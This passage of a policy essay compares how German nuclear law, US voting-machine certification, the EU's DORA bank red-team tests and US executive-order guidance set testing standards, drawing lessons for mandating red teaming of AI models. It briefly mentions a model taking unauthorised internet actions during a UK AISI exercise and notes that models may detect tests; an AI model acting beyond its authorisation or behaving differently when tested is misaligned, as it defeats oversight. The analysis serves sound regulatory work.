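The Atomic Energy Act doesn't specify what an applicant should build. Dieter Smidt, who directed reactor development at the Karlsruhe nuclear research centre, described the consequences in the same lectures. Planning a plant took years, and authorities sometimes demanded changes to the basic design late in the process. Licensing had become slow and expensive over the previous decade, in part because nobody was sure what the state of science and technology was. Smidt also wondered whether this discouraged companies from making improvements. AI developers might have a similar worry, since regulators could then expect a company that published a better red-teaming method to use it every time.

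New requirements could also make plants worse. In 1974 official guidelines set very cautious requirements for the load that a reactor's containment vessel must withstand after a loss of coolant. Manufacturers could meet these requirements only with high-strength steels, which turned out to be less tough and prone to welding faults. The industry later stopped using these steels. An administrative court in Freiburg demanded a protective structure against bursting for a planned plant at Wyhl, although nobody had built such a structure anywhere. Smidt considered this demand technically unsound.

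He still thought the wording had been worthwhile. He believed the safety of German plants had improved enormously in ten years because each new licence could take account of what engineers had learned since the last one. Licensing also reduced the uncertainty, since applicants learned whether a plant met the standard before it went into operation. If a statute imposed an open-ended duty to red-team without requiring a licence, a developer might learn only after release, from a regulator or a court, that its testing was inadequate.

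### Commissions and technical rules

Expert bodies gave the phrase much of its practical meaning. The Reactor Safety Commission advised the authorities and issued guidelines, including those of 1974. The Radiation Protection Commission dealt with radiation, and the Nuclear Safety Standards Commission (KTA) wrote technical rules for plants. According to the article in energie | wasser-praxis, private standards bodies generally write most of the rules for the least demanding formula, while public committees or the authorities do so for the other two.

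By 1981 the Reactor Safety Commission had to work out when a finding counts as part of the state of science and technology. Smidt proposed that specialists should broadly agree on the finding and that experiments should have confirmed it, because not every laboratory paper represents the state of science. Smidt also proposed that engineers first try out larger changes on a prototype and consider the whole plant, so that an improvement in one place did not cause trouble in another.

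The crack sensor would probably pass these tests, since it has worked in trials and in three plants. A precaution that nobody could yet build would fail them, although the Constitutional Court had said that a lack of technical means was no excuse. Smidt's criteria would have made the law easier to apply by bringing the third formula closer to the second. The legal scholar Lukes made a related complaint that the judges had reduced "science and technology" to science alone.

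Expert review could also find faults before they caused an accident. A German study of reactor risks found that a relief valve might stick open, which led to a demand for an additional automatic valve. A valve of this kind later stuck open in the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in the United States. The Reactor Safety Commission used both the study and the accident to draw up about ten new requirements, and plants had carried out many of them by 1981. Parliament did not have to amend the Act for any of these changes.

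For radiation, regulations set a numerical limit of 30 millirem on the dose a plant could cause. In 1980 the Federal Administrative Court treated the Act as requiring no precautions beyond those needed to meet the dose limits, reasoning that the remaining risk was smaller than the risk from natural radiation. Ossenbühl did not think such comparisons could justify an additional risk, however small. But an operator could at least look up the limit and measure whether the plant met it.

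German law, like American federal law, limits how far a statute can delegate this work to private bodies. Ernst Benda, who was president of the Constitutional Court in 1981 but had not sat on the Kalkar case, explained that a static reference is constitutionally safe but often too rigid. Most German lawyers considered a dynamic reference to private standards unconstitutional because it would let private associations make law.

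A presumption of conformity avoids this problem. German energy law presumed that gas companies met the generally recognised rules of technology if they followed those of DVGW, the gas and water industry's standards body. A company could follow other rules, but then had to prove that they too were generally recognised. Benda saw advantages in presumptions but warned that committees' rules largely determine what counts as the state of the art in practice and may keep it from changing. An open-ended term can therefore become as rigid as a named standard if everyone follows the committee's current document.

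### Who has the final say

The Constitutional Court acknowledged that such terms move decisions from parliament to agencies and, when someone sues, to judges. Benda thought that expert committees should represent the range of scientific opinion, including minority views, but not society, since they would then become a kind of second parliament. But he accepted that deciding how much risk people must tolerate involves a value judgment, which scientific expertise does not qualify anyone to make for the public. He wanted parliament to regulate how these committees were composed and how they worked. Until it did, he thought, courts should fully review any committee guidelines that an agency adopted.

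The Federal Administrative Court gave judges a smaller role in 1985, when it ruled on the Wyhl plant. According to a summary of the ruling quoted in *Biblis Klagebegruendung*, a later court filing by the anti-nuclear campaign group IPPNW, judges may not replace the executive's assessment of a scientific dispute, or of the resulting risk, with their own. This left the licensing authorities with most of the power to decide what the state of science and technology required. Those authorities were government ministries, so they answered to elected politicians, but Smidt thought political motives sometimes influenced which precautions they demanded.

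According to *The Fast Breeder SNR 300*, a history of the project, builders completed the Kalkar reactor in 1985, but it never received an operating licence because the governing party of North Rhine-Westphalia had turned against nuclear power. The project ended in March 1991. Today the clause applies only when operators modify or decommission existing installations, because the Act no longer permits new nuclear power plants.

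## American voting machines and the committee that drafts their tests

The Help America Vote Act of 2002 is the kind of law on expert committees that Benda had wanted in Germany. It created an advisory body to draft requirements for voting machines, named the organisations that would fill many of its seats, and set out the steps for turning a draft into an official guideline.

Congress acted because of the 2000 presidential election, when officials and lawyers in Florida spent weeks disputing punch-card ballots that voters had not punched cleanly. The government had issued voluntary guidelines for voting machines since 1990, but no statute explicitly made an agency responsible for them, and federal auditors found them incomplete and out of date, according to Shanton's *Federal Standards and Guidelines for Voting Systems* (2023), written for Congress. The Act made a new agency with four commissioners,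 the Election Assistance Commission (EAC), responsible for the guidelines.

Congress wrote a few requirements into the Act itself. For example, machines used in federal elections must let voters correct a ballot before casting it and must produce a paper record for recounts. For counting errors, the Act uses a static reference. Machines must meet the error rate in federal standards as they stood on the day the Act became law, according to the text reproduced by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Congress left most of the technical detail, including most security requirements, to guidelines that the EAC can revise.

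### From draft to guideline

The Technical Guidelines Development Committee helps the EAC's executive director write the draft. It has 15 members, including the director of NIST, who chairs it and appoints the other 14 jointly with the EAC's commissioners. ANSI and the IEEE, an engineers' society, get one seat each, and two seats go to state election directors from different parties. Equal numbers of members must come from the EAC's two larger boards and from the Access Board, a federal body concerned with access for disabled people. In practice each of the three has had two seats, according to the EAC's page *TGDC Members*, and the remaining four go to other technical experts. Members are unpaid, and NIST provides research when they ask for it.

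The U.S. Code's *Title 52—Voting and Elections* sets out the next steps. The executive director sends the proposed guidelines to the two larger boards for comment. The Standards Board has 110 members, with one state and one local election official from each state and several other jurisdictions. The Board of Advisors has 35 members, most of them chosen by congressional leaders and by associations of governors, mayors and other officials. The EAC must also publish the proposal, take public comments and offer a public hearing. The commissioners can vote once the boards have had the proposal for 90 days, and at least three must approve the guidelines for them to be adopted.

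The EAC may reject any of this advice. The executive director only has to "take into consideration" the committee's recommendations, and the commissioners only have to do the same with the boards' comments. But the EAC cannot skip these steps. When the commissioners adopt a guideline, the committee must publish its recommendations in the Federal Register, so anyone can see where the two differ. The Act also prevents private parties from owning rights in the guidelines, which avoids the kind of copyright dispute that arose over ASTM's standards.

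The Election Assistance Commission (EAC) soon used its freedom to reject the committee's advice. The committee delivered a new draft in August 2007, and the public sent more than 3,000 comments by the following May. According to the EAC's *Voluntary Voting System Guidelines*, the agency then decided to revise its 2005 guidelines instead of adopting the draft.

Private laboratories test the machines. NIST assesses the laboratories and recommends some of them, and the commissioners of the Election Assistance Commission vote on whether to accredit them. The Commission's *Voting System Test Laboratory Program Manual Version 3.1* (2026) forbids a laboratory to certify a machine it helped to develop. The manual counts any testing done for the manufacturer outside a state or federal certification programme as development. But manufacturers choose and pay their laboratories, much as OpenAI chose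 the private organisations that attacked GPT-5.6. Shanton describes proposals in Congress to have manufacturers pay into a common fund instead.

### Checking requirements and attacking the machine

The current guidelines, version 2.0, contain about 1,200 requirements, according to slides from the Election Assistance Commission (EAC), *NASS Summer Conference* (2025). Many are broad, so the EAC also publishes "test assertions", which break some of them into specific conditions a laboratory can check. One important requirement is software independence, which means an undetected software fault must not be able to cause an undetectable change in the result. A machine can meet it by producing a paper record that voters check and officials can later compare with the count.

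Checks like these can miss faults that nobody thought of when writing the requirements. The committee therefore asked NIST to draft rules for open-ended testing, in which a team with the complete source code, the documentation and a working machine looks for any way to break the machine's security. NIST's *Open Ended Vulnerability Testing for Software Independent Voting Systems* (2007) explains that such a test can show that a machine is insecure but never that it is secure.

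NIST suggested that the team start with the machine's design, its code and its earlier test results, since poorly tested parts are more likely to hide faults. Team members would then brainstorm ways to break in without judging them. Next they would strike out ideas that earlier tests had disproved and add known faults from public databases, including faults in similar products. Attacks that could change an election's outcome had the highest priority, ahead of those that could stop people voting or reveal how they voted. NIST advised against dismissing an attack just because it was difficult, since attackers' scripts usually become public and others can use them. Jailbreaks of AI models also usually become public, which lets others reuse them.

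The committee's 2007 draft included vulnerability testing, but the Election Assistance Commission (EAC) set that draft aside. The EAC added adversarial testing only when it adopted version 2.0 of the guidelines in 2021, and put the procedure in its programme manual instead of the guidelines. The EAC's *Voting System Testing and Certification Program Manual, Version 3.0* repeats much of NIST's 2007 goal almost word for word, but adds that the test "must not be open ended" or delay certification unacceptably.

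The manual divides this work, which it calls penetration testing, into two phases. In the first, the laboratory assembles a team with expertise in penetration testing, software testing and elections. It analyses how someone might subvert this particular machine, and an EAC official approves or rejects the analysis. In the second phase, the team sets up the machine as it would be in a real election and attacks it, guided by the analysis. Its report ranks the vulnerabilities by likelihood and impact. The manufacturer must then attest, in a statement on the EAC's website, that it has addressed all the critical ones.

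The manual specifies the team's skills, what the team receives, who approves its plan and what happens to its findings. It doesn't list the attacks, so a laboratory can try a new kind without waiting for a new edition. But the test covers only the devices voters use and the equipment that counts votes, and a cautious official could refuse a plan that looked slow or expensive. Free Speech For People, a campaign group, has called the programme flawed.

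If testers miss a fault in a voting machine, officials can still use the paper record to correct the count. Red teaming has no such backup. If testers miss a jailbreak and someone uses it to get instructions for a weapon, the developer can fix the model but can't take the instructions back.

### Where the time went

The EAC has adopted three versions of the guidelines. It needs a quorum of three commissioners to act, and it has been without that quorum three times.

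| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2005 | EAC adopts version 1.0 |
| August 2007 | Committee delivers a draft replacement |
| December 2010 to January 2015 | No quorum |
| March 2015 | EAC adopts version 1.1 |
| March 2018 to February 2019 | No quorum |
| February 2021 | EAC adopts version 2.0 |
| November 2022 | EAC accredits the first laboratory for version 2.0 |
| July 2025 | EAC certifies the first machine to version 2.0 |
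| Since July 2026 | No quorum |

Version 2.0 was slow to draft. Work officially began in 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Voluntary Voting System Guidelines (VVSG)*, and a draft of the detailed requirements is dated 29 February 2020. The 2007 draft had taken only about 20 months from the adoption of version 1.0. For version 2.0, the EAC and NIST opened seven working groups to anyone, and some election officials complained that this made the groups less useful to them.

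Adoption caused the longest delay. More than seven and a half years passed between the 2007 draft and version 1.1, which made only minor changes to version 1.0. The EAC lacked a quorum for just over four of those years. Shanton reports that the delay made it harder for some states and manufacturers to deal with new security threats. In 2018, new guidelines were ready to move forward but again had to wait because of vacancies on the commission, according to a 2019 article reposted by Democracy Chronicles. With a quorum in place, the EAC adopted version 2.0 within a year of the February 2020 draft.

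Hart InterCivic's Verity Vanguard 1.0 became the first machine certified to version 2.0 almost four and a half years after the version was adopted. For the first 21 months, no laboratory was accredited to test to the new version. Testing the machine later took about 6,000 hours over about a year. Hart probably spent much of the remaining time designing the machine and preparing it for testing.

Shanton found that the EAC never certified a machine to version 1.1. Manufacturers could still have changes to their machines tested against version 1.0, and they generally did. In 2022 the EAC decided to stop most testing to an old version 12 months after it accredits the first laboratory for a new one. But it made exceptions for security updates, bug fixes and some other changes, and older machines keep their certificates. The EAC's *Certified Voting Systems* shows that it certified the ClearVote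 2.5 system under the 2005 guidelines on 19 November 2025, presumably through one of these exceptions.

### How voluntary guidelines become law

Federal law does not require anyone to use a machine that meets the guidelines. States choose their own voting machines, and the Act lets them set requirements stricter than its own. According to *What State Election Officials Should Know* (2025), by the manufacturer Clear Ballot, a state can rely on the federal requirements or choose which of them to include in its own rules. By 2020, 37 states and the District of Columbia had adopted some or all of the federal programme.

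If a state's law requires federal certification, a manufacturer can't sell an uncertified machine there. In September 2026, after a process of nearly two years, the EAC certified the first open-source voting system, made by VotingWorks. Its director said that VotingWorks could now offer the system in almost every state, up from only a few (Stella, 2026, *Despite Trump’s efforts to kneecap it, a key federal election agency*). Many states also run their own certification. In April 2026, nine months after the EAC certified the Verity Vanguard, Texas became the sixth state to approve it.

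A state law that simply requires federal certification works much like a dynamic reference, except that a federal agency makes the changes instead of a private body. State legislators can take back control by amending the law, but until they do, they depend on the EAC to keep the guidelines current.

### An agency without commissioners

In March 2025 President Trump ordered the EAC to start changing the guidelines to include specific provisions. Lawsuits over the order were still pending on 1 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commission Without Commissioners* (2026). By then the EAC could not have adopted the changes, because it had no commissioners left. One had resigned in April 2026, and on 9 July the White House dismissed two of the remaining three and allowed the other to resign.

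The agency's staff continue to certify machines because earlier commissioners delegated that power to them. But the Election Assistance Commission (2026) explained in August that nobody can adopt or modify guidelines, change the manuals, accredit a laboratory or revoke a laboratory's accreditation. Barbara Simons, who has advised the agency since 2008, told Stella that the guidelines are "frozen in time" until it has commissioners again.

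### What the advice bought and what it cost

The three advisory bodies gave the EAC knowledge that its small staff could hardly have had. Election officials know how poll workers use the machines, the Access Board represents disabled voters, and NIST's research shaped the usability requirements. The Act reserves no seats for manufacturers or the Department of Homeland Security, which took on election security after 2016, but both have joined the committee as technical experts.

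The process also made the guidelines more acceptable to people who distrust each other. In 2021 all four commissioners voted for version 2.0, and most states had adopted at least part of the federal programme, though no federal law required them to. But *FSFP's Statement on the U.S. Election Assistance Commission's Vote* (2021), from Free Speech For People, welcomed the requirement of software independence while accusing the EAC of weakening security provisions without following the procedure the Act prescribes. The boards' review gives little protection if the agency can make important changes afterwards.

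The 90 days reserved for the boards were a small part of the delay. Empty seats and slow adoption by manufacturers caused far more of it, and a legislature could address both without giving up expert advice. But five years of drafting would be too long for red teaming. Expert panels for AI also have to decide which details need the full procedure.

In 2016 the committee proposed that commissioners vote on short, general principles and that the staff maintain the detailed technical requirements. An internal legal opinion questioned whether the Act allowed this, so the EAC dropped the plan to give the staff that authority. It kept the division into principles and requirements, but changes to either still need three commissioners' votes. Congress could have avoided this problem by giving the staff power over technical details in the Act. It could also have provided for vacancies, for example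 by letting the staff adopt urgent security changes until new commissioners arrive.

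## Red-team tests required of European banks

Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required the most important banks to let a red team attack their working computer systems. This requirement is the closest example of a binding minimum standard for red teaming. Article 26 of DORA calls the exercise threat-led penetration testing, because the testers imitate criminals or hostile states that might attack that bank (EUR-Lex). Most of the detail is in the European Commission's *Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190*, which took effect on 8 July 2025 (National Law Review, 2025).

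An ordinary penetration test looks for technical faults, often in a single system. A threat-led test examines whether an attacker could get in from outside and reach something important, by fooling staff and exploiting procedures as well as software. DORA requires all but the smallest financial firms to test the systems behind their critical functions at least once a year, but lets them choose whichever kinds of test are appropriate. It requires threat-led tests only from selected firms.

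### Which banks must take part

The European Central Bank (ECB) selects which of the "significant" banks it supervises directly must undergo red-team tests, and national authorities select from the rest. For example, the *TIBER-MT and DORA TLPT-MT National Implementation Document* (2025), from Malta's financial regulator, the MFSA, leaves out significant banks because the ECB handles their tests.

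Authorities must require tests of any bank that regulators class as systemically important, unless they find that its risks or its effect on the financial system don't justify a test. They can add another firm after considering, for example, how easily customers could replace its services. The duty also covers some stock exchanges, the largest insurers, and payment companies that handled more than €150 billion in each of the two previous years. A selected firm must have a test at least every three years, though its supervisor can ask for tests more or less often.

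### One test from start to finish

When the ECB notifies a large bank that it must undergo a red-team test, the bank appoints someone to lead the test and has three months to send the ECB a project plan and a code name. A small control team then manages the test in secret. The blue team, the staff who defend the bank's systems, must not know about it, because people who expect an attack are more alert than usual.

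Within six months of the notification, the bank must propose a scope for the test. It lists all its critical or important functions, such as payments, and explains why it has included or left out each one. It also proposes flags, which are objectives the testers will try to reach, such as control of the server that releases large payments. The bank's board approves the proposal, and then the ECB does. If a function depends on an outside company, such as a cloud provider, the test can include that company. Banks that use the same provider can share one test.

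The bank hires a threat intelligence provider, which typically spends about four weeks finding out what an attacker could learn. Its report covers leaked staff passwords, web addresses that resemble the bank's, vulnerable software, and information for sale on the dark web. It also describes who might attack the bank and how. The report must include one scenario that disrupts a service, one that corrupts data and one that exposes confidential information. The control team's leader then chooses at least three scenarios, no more than one of which may be based on a threat that nobody has yet observed.

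The testers then write a plan that lists the methods they may and may not use, and both the control team and the ECB must approve it. The attack lasts at least 12 weeks and takes place on systems that customers are using. Testers might steal an employee's password with a false email, use it to enter the network, and move from machine to machine towards the payment server. They report their progress every week. If they get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as an ordinary employee's account, so that they can still test what a more patient attacker would do next.

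Testing a live bank could cause the harm it is meant to prevent, so the rules forbid testers from intentionally interrupting critical functions, destroying equipment without permission or extending the test to systems outside the agreed scope. The control team's leader can suspend the attack if it threatens real damage. Afterwards, the testers must remove any malware they installed and securely delete the passwords they obtained.

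Once the attack ends, the control team tells the defenders that it was a test. The testers have four weeks to report which routes worked and which failed. Within ten weeks, the defenders must report what they noticed, and both groups must replay the attack together. In the replay, they compare what the testers did with what the defenders saw. They also do "purple teaming", a joint exercise in which they can try attacks that the testers had no time for.

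Once the ECB confirms that both reports are complete, the bank has eight weeks to submit a summary and a remediation plan. For each finding, the plan gives the underlying cause, the proposed correction, the expected completion date, the people responsible and the risk of doing nothing.

Finally, the ECB issues an attestation that the bank carried out the test according to the rules. The attestation lists the dates, the functions in scope, the length of the attack and the documents that the ECB examined. Authorities in other EU countries can rely on it. The test has no pass mark, so a bank whose testers reached every flag can receive the same attestation as one whose defenders kept them from reaching any. A bank that used all the time allowed and had the shortest permitted attack would need about 14 months to complete the process, not counting the time the ECB takes to approve documents.

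### Who may carry out the attack

An outside red team needs a manager with at least five years' experience in penetration testing and red teaming, and at least two other testers with two years each. Together they must have worked on at least five earlier assignments, and they must supply five references. The threat intelligence provider needs a manager with five years' experience in that field and a colleague with two, who together must have worked on three earlier assignments. Both the red team and the intelligence provider must be insured against misconduct and negligence. The bank cannot sign the contracts if the authority thinks the candidates do not meet these requirements. In exceptional circumstances, the bank may hire people who don't meet all of them if it takes measures against the added risk and records those measures.

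Significant banks must always use outside testers. Other firms may use their own staff if the authority agrees, but must bring in outsiders for every third test. With one test every three years, outsiders might attack such a firm only once in nine years. The European Commission counts a mixed team as internal, so adding one outsider to a team of staff does not meet the requirement for an outside test. An internal team needs a leader and at least two other members, all of whom must have worked for the firm or its group's technology provider for the past 12 months. The threat intelligence provider, which researches the firm's likely attackers, must always come from outside.

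### How central-bank guidance became law

Most of this procedure comes from a voluntary framework called TIBER-EU, short for Threat Intelligence-based Ethical Red Teaming. The ECB and the EU's national central banks developed it and published it in May 2018, according to the ECB's *TIBER-EU*. It combined mandatory requirements for every test with optional ones that each country could adapt.

In DORA, EU legislators told the three European supervisory authorities (for banking, insurance and pensions, and securities markets) to draft detailed testing rules "in accordance with the TIBER-EU framework". The authorities also needed the ECB's agreement, which gave one of the framework's creators a say in how it became law. Their draft was due in July 2024, and the Commission adopted the final regulation in February 2025.

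The regulation openly copies the TIBER-EU framework's method and structure, including the control team, the blue team and the authority's test managers. The Commission based the 12-week minimum on earlier TIBER-EU tests. Those tests also showed the value of having at least two test managers, so the regulation requires a manager and at least one alternate.

The supervisory authorities consulted the public on their draft, analysed its costs and benefits, and asked groups representing the industry and other interested parties for advice. The final text makes several allowances for practical difficulties, such as an exception for less experienced testers. The annex on attestations refers to "Article 5(3), second subparagraph", but Article 5 has no third paragraph. The reference presumably dates from an earlier draft, since that exception is now in Article 7(2).

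DORA does not say which edition of TIBER-EU the authorities had to follow, but this does not work like a dynamic reference because the Commission wrote the requirements out in full in its own regulation. To change banks' legal duties, the Commission would have to amend that regulation. The duties would stay the same if the central banks published a stricter edition of TIBER-EU. A weaker edition would not excuse banks either, because they may use TIBER-EU only as far as it is consistent with DORA and the regulation.

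So far, the framework has changed to match the law. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework updated to align with DORA* (2025) announced the new edition on 11 February 2025, two days before the Commission adopted the regulation. The framework is still useful because the legal text leaves a lot unexplained. The law firm summary *European Central Bank Publishes Paper on TIBER-EU*, by A&O Shearman, says the ECB suggested that running these tests from the legal rules alone would be challenging. Regulation Tomorrow's *ECB issues TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide* (2025) reports that in November 2025 the ECB adopted TIBER-EU for the tests of significant banks.

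Banks therefore have a binding minimum to meet and separate guidance that central banks can revise without legislation. Public bodies wrote both, so the EU also avoided the objection, raised in America and Germany, to letting private associations make law.

### Fixing the process but not the techniques

The regulation specifies who tests, how long the attack lasts, who approves the plan and what happens to the findings, but it doesn't list the attacks to use. Its introduction describes the usual stages of an attack, from gathering information to reaching the target, and leaves the choice of tools to the testers. Each test begins with threat intelligence, meaning new research on who might attack the bank and how, so tests in 2025 and 2028 could follow the same legal text and use quite different attacks.

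In July 2026 Buch, who chairs the ECB's Supervisory Board, warned the heads of significant banks that AI models could find software faults and write working attacks at unprecedented speed (*Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, 2026). Buch considered DORA's requirements still valid, and asked each bank for an action plan by 31 October. Later that month the three supervisory authorities (ESAs) suggested in *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks from frontier AI* (2026) that firms simulate AI-assisted attacks, but said that their suggestions added no new requirements.

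The existing rules already allow a threat intelligence provider to propose a test scenario in which criminals use an AI agent to break into the bank. If no criminals are known to have done this, the bank can use its one scenario for unobserved threats. A law that listed the attack techniques of 2022 would have needed an amendment to allow this.

The numbers in a process rule can also go out of date. The ESAs warn that AI-driven attackers can exploit a fault shortly after it appears, so periodic checks such as annual penetration tests may not be enough. DORA requires a threat-led test at least every three years. Supervisors can ask an individual bank to test more often, but legislators would have to amend DORA to change the general interval. The 12-week minimum is easier to change because it is only in the Commission's regulation. A legislature writing a similar law should put the numbers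 most likely to change in the rules that are easiest to amend.

Process rules also cannot guarantee a good test. A team with the required experience could spend 12 weeks on attacks it has used for years. Testers' years of experience and number of past assignments are easy to check, but they don't show that the testers know the latest methods. The main protection against a weak test is the authority's test managers, who review the intelligence report and the plan, receive weekly updates and must agree before the attack can end. The regulation's introduction says they should be skilled enough to challenge the testers' proposals.

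The manual for American voting machines takes the same approach, but it addresses the risk that tests will last too long, while DORA sets a minimum length. A minimum is easier to impose on banks because they stay open during the test, whereas a manufacturer may be unable to sell a voting machine until testing ends.

### What carries over to AI models

Much of the procedure would suit AI developers. A law could require outside testers, a minimum testing time, a plan that a regulator approves, and a deadline for correcting what the testers find. In the joint replay, testers could show the developer's monitoring staff which attacks their programs had missed. The rules on safe testing may be even more valuable. A plan that had to list permitted and forbidden methods might have prevented GPT-5.6 Sol's unauthorised actions on the internet during UK AISI's exercise.

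The timing would have to change for AI models, which outside testers have examined in days or weeks. A 12-week attack would have taken up nearly all the time between OpenAI's reports on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and the full 14-month procedure would span several releases. A test every three years would miss most releases. The duty to test would instead need to apply whenever a developer releases a much more capable model or substantially changes a model's safeguards, and the minimum length of each test would need to be shorter.

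The experience requirements would also be hard to meet. Red teaming of AI is so new that few teams could find a manager with five years' experience of attacking language models. A legislature could count experience in related fields, such as computer security or biosecurity, and raise the requirement as the profession grows.

Banks can also list the critical functions they need to protect and the systems behind them, and supervisors can check the list. A general-purpose model has no comparable list, because people use it for many different things and the harm often happens outside the developer's organization. A developer would have to choose which dangers to test for, and could leave out one that later proved serious. A requirement like DORA's to explain why a function is out of scope would help, since the developer would at least have to justify its omissions to a regulator.

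Threat intelligence is harder to adapt to AI. Banks have long records of real attacks, so it makes sense for DORA to allow only one scenario based on an unobserved threat. Some of the worst dangers from AI, such as a model that helps someone make a new biological weapon, may have no precedent, and under DORA's limit most of the test would cover familiar kinds of misuse. A law for AI would need to allow more scenarios based on unobserved threats, and testers would have less evidence about which were realistic.

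It is also harder to hide a test from an AI model than from a bank's defenders. The bank can tell only a few people about the test, but confidentiality rules can't stop a model from detecting one on its own.

The greatest difficulty is deciding what counts as a successful attack. Testers at a bank can readily tell whether they have gained control of the payment server. With an AI model, one tester may count any answer that breaks the developer's policy, while another counts only an answer that would help a criminal. OpenAI set its own criteria for GPT-5.6, and another developer could reasonably choose different ones. A law could require testers to write down their own flags before they start and have a regulator approve them. For example, a flag might be getting correct instructions for a specified dangerous task in at least three of ten attempts. The statute would not need to contain that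 definition, so testers could change it for the next model. But the regulator would need enough expertise to recognise a flag that was too hard to reach.

Central banks published TIBER-EU seven years before the binding rules took effect, so European supervisors could learn from voluntary tests what to require. UK AISI and CAISI are building similar experience with AI models, but they don't yet have a common procedure that a legislature could copy as the EU copied TIBER-EU. Waiting seven years for one would leave several generations of models without a legal minimum. A legislature could instead start with requirements that need little agreement about methods, such as independent testers, written plans and deadlines for corrections, and let a regulator add more detailed rules as it learns from the tests.

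## American federal guidance on AI red teaming since 2023

The United States began writing federal guidelines for AI red teaming before there was an agreed method. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 required NIST to write them and the Commerce Department to make companies report the results of tests based on them. President Trump revoked the order less than 15 months later, while the guidelines were still a draft.

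An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, and the next president can revoke it. It can impose duties on companies only if a statute already gives the president that power. For that power, Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president demand information from companies to judge whether American industry can support national defence.

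### A duty that rested on an unwritten document

The order, printed in the Federal Register (2023), defined red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". It added that this testing often takes place in a controlled environment and with the developer's help, and that dedicated teams using adversarial methods do most of it. The flaws could be harmful or discriminatory outputs, unexpected behaviour or risks of misuse. Words like "often" describe a practice without requiring it, so the definition set no minimum standard for testing.

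The guidelines were supposed to supply the detail. NIST had 270 days, until 26 July 2024, to establish procedures for developers to red-team their models. But the Commerce Secretary had only 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", meaning general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security or public health. Until the Secretary set other technical conditions, the reporting requirement covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Companies had to report how each model performed in red teaming "based on guidance developed by NIST", although the first reports were due about six months before that guidance.

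An interim rule covered the gap. Until NIST produced its guidance, companies had to report the results of any red teaming they had done in four areas:

- help with making or using biological weapons
- finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities
- using software or tools to influence real or virtual events
- the possibility that a model could copy or spread itself

The interim rule required companies to disclose the results of any such tests but not to run them, so a company that had run none had nothing to report. The order did not explain whether, once the guidance existed, a company that ignored NIST's methods would be in breach or would simply have nothing relevant to report.

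The order referred to NIST's guidance without naming an edition, because none existed yet. NIST could presumably have changed what companies reported by revising its guidelines, much as the publisher of a standard can under a dynamic reference, though NIST is a public agency. But when the president signed the order in October 2023, nobody could know how much testing the guidance would call for.

### What NIST had to find out

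In December 2023 NIST (2023) asked the public, among other things, which risks red teaming can reveal, how the testers' access affects the results, what steps an exercise should follow, what mix of skills a team needs and whether small organisations could afford red teaming. It also asked whether testers should examine a model, the system built around it or a particular deployment. The choice matters because an attack that works on a model alone may fail against the whole system, as the GPT-5.6 tests showed.

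NIST accepted comments on what red teaming should consist of until 2 February 2024. On 26 January, a week before that deadline, the Commerce Department sent developers its first mandatory survey, which required them to report red-team results.

Some computer security specialists were uneasy about the breadth of the order. In its comments, the Hacking Policy Council, which works on rules for security research, stressed the difference between security testing and other testing (Mitchell, 2024, *Security group weighs in on testing, red-teaming aspects of NIST role*). The order's definition covered both, although breaking into a computer system and finding discriminatory answers take different skills. *What Biden's plan to rely on ethical hacking for AI safety leaves* (Axios, 2023) reported that other experts feared policymakers were relying on red teaming to solve every AI safety problem.

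In February 2024 the Commerce Department launched a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and other groups to support the US AI Safety Institute, a new body within NIST. On 26 July, the deadline, NIST published a first draft of guidance on managing misuse risk. NIST finished its reports on generative AI, secure software and AI standards, according to a NIST page archived by the ACLU of Massachusetts (2025), but the misuse-risk guidance, the closest of these documents to red-teaming guidelines, remained a draft.

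### What the drafts asked of developers

On 15 January 2025, five days before Biden left office, the U.S. AI Safety Institute released a second draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). The draft cites the order's instruction on red teaming and sets out seven voluntary objectives. Developers should identify how people might misuse a model, plan for that risk, protect the model from theft, measure the risk, reduce it before deployment, watch for misuse afterwards and disclose how they did this. The practices listed under each objective are examples, and organisations may meet the objectives in whatever way they "deem appropriate and proportionate". Appendices apply the advice to chemical, biological and cyber misuse.

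The institute acknowledged the limits of its advice, calling the approaches "still nascent". Testers may lack the time, equipment or rare expertise that an attacker has. Imitating an attacker faithfully can be dangerous or unethical, for example if it means trying to make a volatile substance. A cheap early test may suggest a danger that a more realistic test doesn't confirm. The institute accepted that developers might make progress on some objectives without fully achieving them.

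This candour was useful to developers, but it would have made the draft a weak legal reference. The draft let companies choose their own practices, so a company reporting results "based on" it could have justified almost any test.

Commenters disagreed about how definite the guidance could be. SIIA, a software industry association, wanted NIST to label practices "aspirational" if they had no technical guidance yet, and complained that the first draft treated all dual-use models alike. In its *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), the Center for Data Innovation asked the institute to cover more, including misuse that spreads through networks of AI systems and a way to report misuse after release.

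The second draft pleased groups with different priorities. The AI Alliance, whose members include technology companies, reported that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. In its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), the Center for AI Policy, a safety advocacy group, praised the fuller advice for other companies in the supply chain and the added detail on timing. Agreement was probably easier because the document was voluntary, whereas a binding text would have had to specify which practices a company could skip.

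### A reporting rule without the guidance

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also tried to make its survey a recurring requirement. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), published in the Federal Register, proposed that a company notify BIS each quarter if it was training a model above the 10^26 threshold or planned to do so within six months. The company would then have 30 days to answer questions from BIS, which would keep the answers confidential. BIS estimated that no more than 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that answering would take them 5,000 hours a year in total.

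The proposed rule repeated the order's definition of red teaming and called for results of "relevant AI red-team testing", but it left out the words that tied the tests to NIST's guidance. The rule could have operated even if NIST never finished the guidance. BIS could also have added questions about new methods without amending the rule, because the rule set only the minimum topics that the questions had to cover. Like the interim rule, though, it would have let BIS learn about poor testing without giving the agency a standard for rejecting it.

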